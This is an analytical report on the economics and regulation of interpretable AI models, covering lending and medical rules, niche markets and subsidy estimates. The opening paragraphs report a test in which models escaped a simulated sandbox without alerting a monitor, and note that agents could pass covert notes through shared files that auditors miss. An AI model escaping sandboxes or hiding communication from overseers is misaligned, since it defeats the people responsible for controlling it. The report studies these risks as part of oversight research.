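The most alarming figure comes from an AISI test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting the monitor, against less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. It was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Most importantly, the monitor saw only the model's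 actions, not its written reasoning, so the result shows how much harder oversight would be without that reasoning, not that the reasoning has stopped being informative.

Developers could also drop the text and let models reason in internal numbers, which may be more efficient. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI report, disagree about whether that will happen.

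There is less evidence about messages between agents. Agents could also communicate in ways the designers didn't intend, for instance by leaving notes in a shared file. People could read such notes once they found them, but an auditor who inspected only the official messages would miss them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents.

A chain of thought is therefore not fully interpretable by design. Changing the text can change the answer, as the causal definition requires, but the model can also compute part of the answer without using the text, and nothing ensures that the text describes that part.

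### Opaque models that write transparent artefacts

An opaque model can also write something transparent and then drop out of the process. The insurer could ask GPT-6 Astra for a short program that calculates payouts:

payout = min(cost, limit) − 500

An insurer's staff can read the program the model wrote, test it on last year's claims and correct it. The insurer then runs the program without the model, and the same claim always gets the same result. Nobody can see why the model proposed a particular rule, but the customer's payout depends only on the rule. A lender could likewise ask a model for a five-line scoring table and test it on past loans. Using feature combinations from a tabular foundation model to improve a generalized additive model (GAM) applies the same idea.

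A flaw can go unnoticed far more easily in a 50,000-line program than in a short set of rules, even though each line is readable. Machine-checked proofs help because a proof checker confirms every step, so people who trust the checker don't have to trust the model or read the proof.

They do have to read what it proves. A checker could confirm that the payout above never exceeds the limit, whatever the repair cost, because the first term can't exceed the limit and subtracting $500 only lowers it. But a customer with a $300 repair would get a payout of −$200, meaning they would owe $200. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't rule out this error because nobody asked for a proof that payouts are never negative.

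This approach doesn't lag behind the frontier, because it uses the best opaque model available and improves whenever that model does. For the same reason, it gives researchers little incentive to build readable networks, since a lender with a good scoring table doesn't need one. It also works only where a compact artefact can do the task, and no short program can detect the dripping described in the customer's letter. Interpretable language models would be most valuable for tasks like this, but these are also the tasks where they are furthest behind opaque models.

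## Can regulated sectors give interpretable models a market to grow in?

Banks, hospitals and courts have to justify their decisions, so some of them might buy an interpretable model even if it performs slightly worse than a black box. Those sales would bring in money while the technology improves. But none of the main rules in US credit, US medicine or the EU's AI law requires an interpretable model. They generally allow a black box with an explanation attached.

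### What a niche has to supply

A protected niche is a market in which rules or buyers' needs shield a new technology from direct competition while it improves. In *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (1998), Kemp, Schot and Hoogma asked how cleaner technologies could take over in transport and farming when few yet met users' needs on performance and price. Their approach, strategic niche management, is to create protected spaces where people use a promising technology, find out whether it is worth having, and help it spread. The plan includes removing the protection in a controlled way.

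Solar cells and fuel cells both had an early niche in spacecraft, where buyers would pay very high prices for light, reliable power. Solar cells then spread to navigation buoys and remote telephone relays, and later to rooftops. Alkaline fuel cells powered the Apollo missions but found little use on Earth, because the carbon dioxide in ordinary air spoils their electrolyte. Spacecraft avoid this problem by carrying pure oxygen. So for a technology to grow beyond its niche, the niche has to provide revenue and lessons that apply elsewhere, and there has to be a next market to move into.

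Revenue can sustain a technology without making it competitive. In Arthur's model, each purchase makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer. If regulated buyers are a tenth of the market and always choose interpretable models, while everyone else chooses black boxes, the black boxes' lead grows by 800 over 1,000 purchases. Interpretable models continue to sell, but unregulated buyers have less and less reason to try them.

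How much a rule protects interpretable models depends on whether it accepts post-hoc explanations. Suppose a black box earns a lender $2 million a year more than an interpretable model. If acceptable explanations cost $300,000 a year, the lender will keep the black box. If the lender also had to spend $2.5 million a year proving that each explanation was correct, it would switch. A rule can therefore protect interpretable models without mentioning them, if it sets a high enough standard for explanations.

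### What US lenders must tell the people they refuse

Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and bars the lender from leaving out a principal one.

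It requires little else. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as the reason. An applicant refused by the five-line scoring table could get the reason "number of accounts in good standing" without learning that the cut-off is 12.

Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons. They may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The comparison group can change the main reason, as it did for the simulated applicant with a recent delinquency, but both methods are acceptable, as is any other method with substantially similar results.

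This text fits scorecards, which give separate points for each factor. A lender using a neural network has to estimate each factor's contribution with an attribution tool, because the network doesn't score factors separately. The interpretation doesn't forbid this. It requires the resulting reasons to be accurate but sets no accuracy test for the tool.

The CFPB used to press harder on this point. In a 2022 circular, it said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a second circular from the next year,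 in which the bureau told lenders not to tick reasons on its sample form if those reasons didn't match the decision.

In May 2025, the bureau withdrew both circulars and other guidance documents, 67 in total according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The withdrawal is "not necessarily final," according to the notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), but the bureau does not intend to prioritize enforcing the guidance in the meantime. Lenders must still give accurate reasons because the withdrawal did not change Regulation B, but it did remove the clearest official warning that an explanation tool might not be good enough.

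A second incentive for lenders to use interpretable models weakened in July 2026, when the CFPB ended the "effects test". Under that test, a lending policy could be illegal because it hit one group harder, even if nobody intended that. A lender worried about the test had good reason to want a model in which it could find the feature responsible for the difference. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists two other changes, neither of them to refusal notices. Some states still apply such a test. Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* mentions a settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender, partly over AI models that could disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen borrowers.

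### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks also have to manage model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 three federal regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped this work since 2011. In its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

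The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives simple models a mild advantage. It treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of complex and important models, so a readable model may be cheaper to approve. But the guidance doesn't require models to be readable. Reviewers may examine a model's theoretical construction, and where that is impractical they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank could therefore satisfy the guidance with a black-box model and a post-hoc interpretability tool.

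A bank could also ignore the guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirms that supervisors will not criticize banks for non-compliance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The bulletin also rescinds a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

The guidance excludes generative AI, including the language models that Guide Labs and OpenAI are trying to make readable, so banks must decide for themselves how to control these models. The regulators said in April that they planned to request information on how banks use them. That request would give advocates of readable models a chance to argue for something stricter.

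### The EU's explanation duties

The EU's AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and helping judges research the law. The Act's *Article 13* requires developers to make such systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers, the organizations that use these systems, may be able to interpret an output without following the computation behind it. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, recommends explainability techniques as one way to comply.

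These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

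The standards matter because the Act presumes that a system that meets them also meets the legal requirements. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) counts one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The remaining standards could define what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice. Readable models would gain an advantage if the standards required developers to test whether an explanation matches the model's computation, but almost none if a good manual were enough.

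AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this requirement without explaining how the model works internally, for instance by telling an applicant that it refused credit because their credit score was below its cut-off.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only certain sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

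The right also covers only what other EU law doesn't already provide, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that it may have limited effect alongside the older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

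Post-hoc tools produce that kind of message, so a lender with a black box might comply, while one that published a long additive model and left the customer to interpret it might not. The law protects the customer's understanding, which a model that an expert can read doesn't guarantee.

### Medicine's exemption for reviewable advice

US medical law rewards interpretability more directly. Software that advises a health professional can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A short scoring table easily meets this condition. Exemption saves developers the time and money that a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review would take.

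But the exemption doesn't strictly require a readable model. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plain-language account of the software's methods, data and validation, which the developer of a black box can also try to write. The exemption also excludes software that analyzes medical images, and about three quarters of the AI devices the FDA has authorized are for radiology. The rule therefore helps simple models least in the largest part of the market, where they are also weakest.

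For devices that do need authorization, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles in 2024, which treat explainability as one part of transparency. In the EU, the original AI Act includes medical devices among the regulated products, which now have until August 2028 to comply. The amending law also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

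### What lenders and hospitals use

Baesens and colleagues describe large collections of decision trees, often with a post-hoc explanation tool, as the standard choice when a lender wants a highly accurate scorecard. Logistic regression remains an important reference for regulators and the industry. This is specialists' judgement, not a count of models in use, but it is what we would expect when the rules accept either approach.

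In a 2024 survey by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three quarters of financial firms used AI. Of the respondents, 46% said they only partially understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. Firms often bought their models from someone else, which made the models harder to understand.

Hospitals also buy models from outside suppliers. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic records, and 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients. The survey doesn't show how many of the models were interpretable, but convenience was clearly a major factor in the choice.

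Convenience can cancel out the benefit of a simple model. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sold an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm used a form of logistic regression, which a doctor could in principle have read, but Epic kept the details private. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients in Michigan, its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

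A better example is 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures from a short recording of brain activity. An algorithm by Ustun and Rudin learned the points from patient data. Five findings add one point each, and a sixth, brief bursts of rhythmic activity, adds two. A patient with those bursts and an earlier seizure scores 3, a 50% risk. A score of 0 means a risk of about 5%, so doctors can safely stop monitoring these patients sooner.

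The developers report that two US hospitals were able to monitor 2.8 times as many patients with the score and saved an estimated $6.1 million in 2018. Doctors can remember it and work it out at the bedside, which surely helped it spread. But the savings came from shorter monitoring, and an accurate black box might have achieved much the same. Nor does the score bring in much revenue for further research, because any hospital can copy it for free. (Rudin had the same problem with the three rules that matched COMPAS.)

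### From loan tables to language models

If regulated sectors adopted many more additive models, researchers would get better at fitting curves to input variables that people have already defined. That is of little use for a language model, which has to learn its own features before anyone can name them. But reviewers might learn something more general, such as how to test whether an explanation is true, and buyers might get used to asking for that test.

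Interpretable language models for banks, clinics and courts would be a more direct route to influencing AI research. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) lists screening job candidates, assisting clinicians, legal discovery and drug design as uses where people expect strict standards. Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, also reports that suppressing concepts in its model, Steerling-8B, cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. That could appeal to a cautious buyer, though 29% is still far too high for a hospital.

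The company's commercial product is at an early stage. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, present a chatbot based on Steerling-8B, open by invitation as a research preview, and ask companies to get in touch about building models for their own fields. They don't name any bank, clinic or court as a customer. For each passage the chatbot writes, users can see which concepts it used and which pieces of training text are most similar. (Similar text didn't necessarily cause the output.)

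Plant and Guo's hiring example shows that much work remains. When asked to describe a computer scientist, the chatbot wrote about a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made its answer gender-neutral, and Plant and Guo conclude that a company could trust it more to support hiring. But an employer needs to know whether the model ranks equally qualified men and women equally, and removing gendered words from one description doesn't test that.

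If such a model read an applicant's file and the concept "overdue debts" contributed most to a refusal, that topic label might serve as a reason under Regulation B, since the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted. But Steerling-8B also uses about 100,000 concepts that it learned without labels. If one of those contributed most, the lender would have to work out what it meant, as it would with an ordinary model.

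Most lenders have the easier option of dividing the work, as the insurer did with the burst pipe. An ordinary language model extracts facts from the file, and a scorecard makes the decision, so the stated reasons come from the scorecard.

Other buyers can check the model's output. A doctor can compare a summary with the patient's record. In legal discovery, lawyers who use a model to search huge collections of documents for evidence can check a random sample of the documents it discarded. If a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the discarded documents are relevant, which may be all a court wants to know.

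Demand for an interpretable language model should therefore be strongest where the model judges the text itself and someone is owed a reason, as when it grades an essay or an interview. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment and education among the areas whose high-risk rules start in December 2027. This market is narrower than "banks, clinics and courts" suggests, and it will depend on unfinished standards.

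### How a niche can trap a technology

Fuel cells worked well in space because their designers could count on pure oxygen. Similarly, a company that sells interpretable models to lenders can count on data with named columns and customers who need about four reasons for each refusal. It will earn more by improving the refusal letters than by working out how a neural network produces its outputs. As it gets better at the letters, its work will become less useful for building an interpretable language model.

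Regulatory protection can also disappear faster than a new technology matures. Within four years of the CFPB's 2022 circular, US agencies had withdrawn it, replaced the old model-risk guidance with a version that banks may ignore, and dropped the effects test. The EU has delayed its rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months. An investor who expects an interpretable language model to take five years to pay off can't rely on any of these rules lasting that long.

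Even lasting rules may strengthen the alternatives to interpretable models. When a regulator accepts post-hoc explanations, every lender with a black-box model has to buy or build a tool to produce them, and that spending improves the tools. Baesens and colleagues note that SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features behind it, has become popular in the industry.

Rudin's 2018 article proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would make anyone who introduces a black box report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. The stronger rule could shut black boxes out of many lending decisions, where interpretable models are already nearly as accurate. It would not yet help interpretable language models, because none performs as well as the best black boxes. Lawmakers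 could extend the rule to protect less accurate interpretable models, but patients and borrowers would then get worse decisions while the technology improved.

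## How large would the subsidy have to be, and who could pay it?

Rules may create some buyers for interpretable language models, but somebody has to pay to train the models before anyone can buy them. If a developer would otherwise have trained an ordinary model, a sponsor only has to cover the difference:

subsidy = sum over years of [(m − 1) × T + extra running costs + research]

Here T is the cost of a competitive ordinary training run in that year, and m is the effective-compute penalty. With T at $1 billion and m at 8, the sponsor pays $7 billion. (A start-up with no ordinary model to replace would need the full $8 billion.)

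### Three years of keeping up

Suppose that the cost of an ordinary run triples every year. The training part of the bill then depends mostly on whether research brings m down:

| Year | Ordinary run | Subsidy if m stays at 8 | Subsidy if m halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion (m = 8) |
| 2 | $3 billion | $21 billion | $9 billion (m = 4) |
| 3 | $9 billion | $63 billion | $9 billion (m = 2) |
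| 4 | $27 billion | $189 billion | nothing (m = 1) |

Over the first three years, the sponsor pays $91 billion if the penalty m stays at 8 and $25 billion if it halves every year. In the second case, the payments then stop because m has reached 1. Nobody has shown that any design's penalty falls that fast.

In a bad intermediate case, m falls from 8 to 2 on schedule and then stays at 2 because part of the penalty is inherent to readability. The fourth year then costs $27 billion, more than the first three together. After watching the penalty fall for three years, the sponsor would have had good reason to expect the payments to end.

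The starting value of m matters even more. These are three-year totals on the same assumptions:

| Penalty at the start | If m stays the same | If m halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $13 billion | $1 billion |
| 8 | $91 billion | $25 billion |
| 300 | $3.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

A penalty of 2 is at the low end of the rough estimate for Guide Labs' diffusion models, 8 is the low end of the range that Mack and colleagues give for the ParityTransformer (8 to 14), and 300 is within the range for OpenAI's weight-sparse models. These designs make very different amounts of the model readable, so paying for the first row would not buy what the last row offers. At 300, the annual bill would rise even if m halved every year, because the cost of a run triples in the same time, and nobody will pay for a weight-sparse frontier model on these terms.

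### What a frontier run costs in 2026

The $1 billion run is a little ahead of published estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a doubling every year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1) and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

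Tripling is therefore near the top of the range for single runs. But the leading companies' total spending on compute, which includes serving customers, has grown faster. You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. With m at 8 and a first run of $1 billion, the growth rate changes the three-year total like this:

| Yearly growth in the cost of a run | If m stays at 8 | If m halves each year |
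|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $49 billion | $17 billion |
| 2.4-fold | $64 billion | $20 billion |
| 3-fold | $91 billion | $25 billion |
| 4-fold | $147 billion | $35 billion |

If the first run costs $500 million, all of these figures halve. The sponsor would then pay $8.5 billion if costs double and m halves each year.

Estimating T from OpenAI's compute spending gives a higher number. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and development, and a tenth of that half to the final training runs of released models, those runs cost $2.5 billion in total. The tenth is based on OpenAI's 2024 spending and the half is a guess, so this estimate shows only that $1 billion is about the right size for one run.

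### Running costs and research

The ParityTransformer's extra running cost is modest. If it takes 1.2 times as much compute per token to run, a sponsor would have to pay $200 million for every $1 billion that an ordinary model costs to run. For a design that costs 100 times as much to run, the sponsor would have to pay $99 billion. This part of the subsidy also grows as more people use the model, which is a drawback when the subsidy is meant to attract users.

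Falling prices help somewhat. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a model that costs eight times as much to run as equally capable rivals costs about what that level of performance cost ten months ago. Customers paid that price then, but now they can buy a cheaper rival.

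Research could easily cost as much as the extra training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on R&D compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's total in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Over roughly the following year, they made up 12.3% of the total at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on things like trial runs, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

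At OpenAI's ratio, a developer spending $1 billion on a training run would spend about $9.4 billion on other research computing. An interpretable project can skip most of that, because findings about data and later training often carry over from dense models. But if it had to repeat a tenth of those experiments in its own design, at eight times the cost, it would spend about $7.5 billion on them, slightly more than the extra $7 billion for the training run itself.

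Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to explore less, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits that idea and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies can't settle it. An interpretable project is a follower in most respects, but nobody ahead of it has explored its architecture. (Salaries add to the total too, though a penalty in compute doesn't multiply them.)

### Who has that kind of money?

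Interpretability start-ups don't have enough money to pay the subsidy. Guide Labs closed a $9 million seed round, led by Initialized Capital, in December 2025 (Chowdhry, 2025). The first-year training subsidy is nearly 800 times that amount at m = 8, and over 100 times even at m = 2.

Public and charitable funders have offered similar amounts. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets academics do post-hoc studies of the insides of large open models. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research, with interpretability as one topic among many. Those two sums and Guide Labs' round add up to less than 1% of $7 billion.

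The frontier companies could pay. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, $7 billion is about nine weeks' spending. But a company that spent it on readability would have nine weeks' less compute than its competitors for everything else, and most customers would notice the missing compute sooner than the readability.

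Governments have paid sums of this size for industrial policy. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidize chip manufacturing, more than the $25 billion in the hopeful case. Politicians could justify that spending by pointing to factories, jobs and fears of depending on Taiwan. A subsidy for an interpretable language model would need a comparably strong argument, and its supporters can't yet say whether the payments would ever end.

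### Cheaper targets

The formula assumes that the sponsor pays for a frontier-sized model every year, which is the most expensive way to support interpretable models. If cheap research can halve m each year without any large runs, a sponsor could wait until the third year, when m is 2, and pay $9 billion instead of $25 billion, or wait another year and pay nothing for training. Early large runs are worth their price only if people can learn something from them that they can't learn from small ones, or if the runs attract users and researchers who would otherwise go elsewhere.

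A sponsor could also fund models below the frontier. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year, and the 12.3% share for final runs implies that it spent about $27 million on those runs for all the models it released. Matching them with a design eight times as expensive would have cost about $190 million more. A government could easily afford that, but it would be a large grant for a foundation.

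Tests of how the penalty changes with size are cheaper still. Denain and Wu convert a run's arithmetic into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

With a chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second, runs at 25% of its peak and rents for $2 an hour (all within the ranges they use), 10^18 operations cost about $2.25. That gives rough prices for several runs that came up earlier:

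| Training run | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| The larger ParityTransformer | 1.6 × 10^20 | $360 |
| Steerling-8B | 8 × 10^22 | $180,000 |
| One of Nvidia's longer 8-billion-parameter runs | 1.8 × 10^23 | $400,000 |
| The same with a penalty of 8 | 1.4 × 10^24 | $3.2 million |
| A weight-sparse model as capable as GPT-3 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | $67 million to $670 million |

These prices cover one successful run, and unusual designs often reach a smaller fraction of the chip's peak speed. Even so, the computing for the largest ParityTransformer cost less than many people spend on a holiday. There is little evidence about interpretable designs partly because hardly anyone has paid to gather it.

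Nvidia's comparison of Mamba-2 with the transformer showed developers what state-space models could do and where they failed. A similar test of an interpretable design would cost about $3.6 million for the two final runs. If final runs made up the same share of total cost as they do at the three companies, the whole project would cost between $16 million and $38 million. The results would show whether m rises or falls with size, which any funder would want to know before paying $25 billion.

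### Paying for a lag or for a permanent penalty

Research grants pay people to look for designs with a lower m, so they are a good fit if the gap exists because few people have worked on the problem. If readability carries a permanent penalty, grants can help researchers discover it but can't remove it.

Free compute works like a research grant for a university group that has a promising design but no way to train it at 8 billion parameters. When a sponsor uses it to pay for frontier-sized runs, it covers the penalty on one model but doesn't change m, so the next model needs the same subsidy.

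A prize is useful when nobody knows whether the penalty is permanent, because if it is, nobody wins and the sponsor keeps the money. Suppose a foundation offered $100 million for the first design to keep the penalty below 2, measured against well-tuned dense models, over three orders of magnitude of compute. The foundation would also have to set a standard for readability, because a team could otherwise lower the penalty by sending more of the computation through an unlabelled residual. Each competitor might have to spend tens of millions of dollars before knowing whether it would win, which would rule out most academics unless they also had grants.

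With an advance purchase commitment, a sponsor promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or to top up its price. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. If an ordinary model is priced at $1 per unit of work and an interpretable one has to be priced at $1.50, topping up the first 10 billion units by 50 cents would cost $5 billion. The interpretable model would keep its customers if its costs fell to $1 per unit before the money ran out, and would otherwise lose them. The developer would still have to raise the money for training, but investors would have a reason to lend it.

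If the penalty is permanent, the subsidy has to be permanent too. A government could provide one by continuing to pay extra for readable models in its own offices. An agency that spends $100 million a year on language models and accepts prices 20% higher would pay an extra $20 million a year, which could support a small supplier but not a frontier developer.

A government could also charge for opacity through licence fees or stricter testing, which customers would pay for through higher prices. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1 billion to train and $3 billion to run over its lifetime. At today's penalties, an interpretable one costs 8 times as much to train and 1.2 times as much to run, or $11.6 billion in total, so a fee on the ordinary model would have to exceed $7.6 billion before a developer switched. If the training multiple, m, fell to 2, the necessary fee would fall to $1.6 billion.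 A legislature might conceivably agree to a $1.6 billion fee for dangerous uses, but a $7.6 billion fee would amount to a ban. Research therefore has to lower m before governments introduce rules that rely on price. Even then, the rules would have to outlast several governments, which recent American rules on explaining credit decisions did not.

### AI systems that do the research

AI systems now do part of AI research, so all of these estimates may soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from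 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for all of the increase.

If agents sped up the search for better interpretable designs enough that m fell fourfold each year instead of twofold, the three-year bill would drop from $25 billion to $10 billion ($7 billion, then $3 billion, then nothing). In a small example of this kind of help, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the construction from coding theory that Mack and colleagues used to limit the overlap between the ParityTransformer's features. Random choices would probably have worked too, but the construction guarantees a limit for every pair of features. Mack and colleagues don't report that it made training any cheaper.

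Dense-model developers get the same help from AI and can afford more of it. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. At that rate, 18 months of AI use by ten researchers would cost as much as Guide Labs' entire seed round, not counting salaries.

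The agents are also weakest at writing code for running and serving models. They succeeded at only 25% of attempts, compared with 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems. Interpretable models need this code, and teams with unusual designs have to write much of it themselves, so the extra speed that sparse models could gain from AI-written kernels may take a while to arrive.

The frontier may speed up as well. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is capabilities advancing at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that the company has already crossed it, based on a report by METR, an independent evaluator that investigated Anthropic. An interpretable project keeps pace with that only if the discoveries reach it and work in its design. Anthropic can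 use a new model for its own research before selling it to anyone, so outsiders are likely to benefit late.

Cheaper exploration does not directly reduce the cost of the final run. As long as m is 8, the sponsor still pays for eight times the compute. Automated research therefore strengthens the case for funding a search for better designs, and makes it less sensible to pay now for a huge model whose design might be obsolete in a year.

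### The same money spent on dense models

Seven billion dollars would fund 3,500 researchers to do post-hoc research for a year, at $2 million each, including salary, agents and experiments. They could study the models people already use, and their work would be useful even if no interpretable model ever caught up.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (April 2026 version) makes a practical case for post-hoc interpretability. It surveys more than 200 papers on a two-step procedure. Researchers first locate the parts of a trained model that cause some behaviour, for example by changing them and watching the output. They then steer the model by strengthening or weakening those parts, retraining only them, or adding a direction to the model's internal activity. Uses include making models safer and less biased, and improving their reasoning, handling of languages and training efficiency. The survey argues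 that scaling from the outside is running into bottlenecks, and that developers will increasingly have to improve models from the inside. If so, companies have a commercial reason to pay for post-hoc tools, but they mostly lack one to pay for interpretable designs.

Mack and colleagues reply that a post-hoc tool may find the wrong parts. They distinguish three things called features: directions that a tool recovers from a model's activity, components that the model's later computation depends on, and real properties of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. A sparse autoencoder might find a direction that tracks nouns perfectly even though the model never uses it. The ParityTransformer's neurons can use only the features that pass through its bottleneck, but attention bypasses the bottleneck.

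The reply is weaker against steering than against description. If researchers change a direction inside a dense model and its behaviour improves, they have found something that affects that behaviour, even if they have missed other things. The reply is stronger when the aim is to rule something out. To show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, researchers need to know what the tool left unexplained, and they can't learn that from a successful edit. Interpretable designs could in principle do better here, but only if they cover the whole computation, and the designs that come closest to doing so have the largest penalties.

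Post-hoc work also has an ongoing cost, because it has to continue for as long as companies release new opaque models. But that cost doesn't depend on m, so it is far smaller at today's penalties. A sponsor with billions to spend on understanding AI would probably learn more from dense models for now. A sponsor with $30 million has a much easier choice, because one good test of an interpretable design at 8 billion parameters would take little away from post-hoc research and could show whether spending billions on such designs is ever worth considering.
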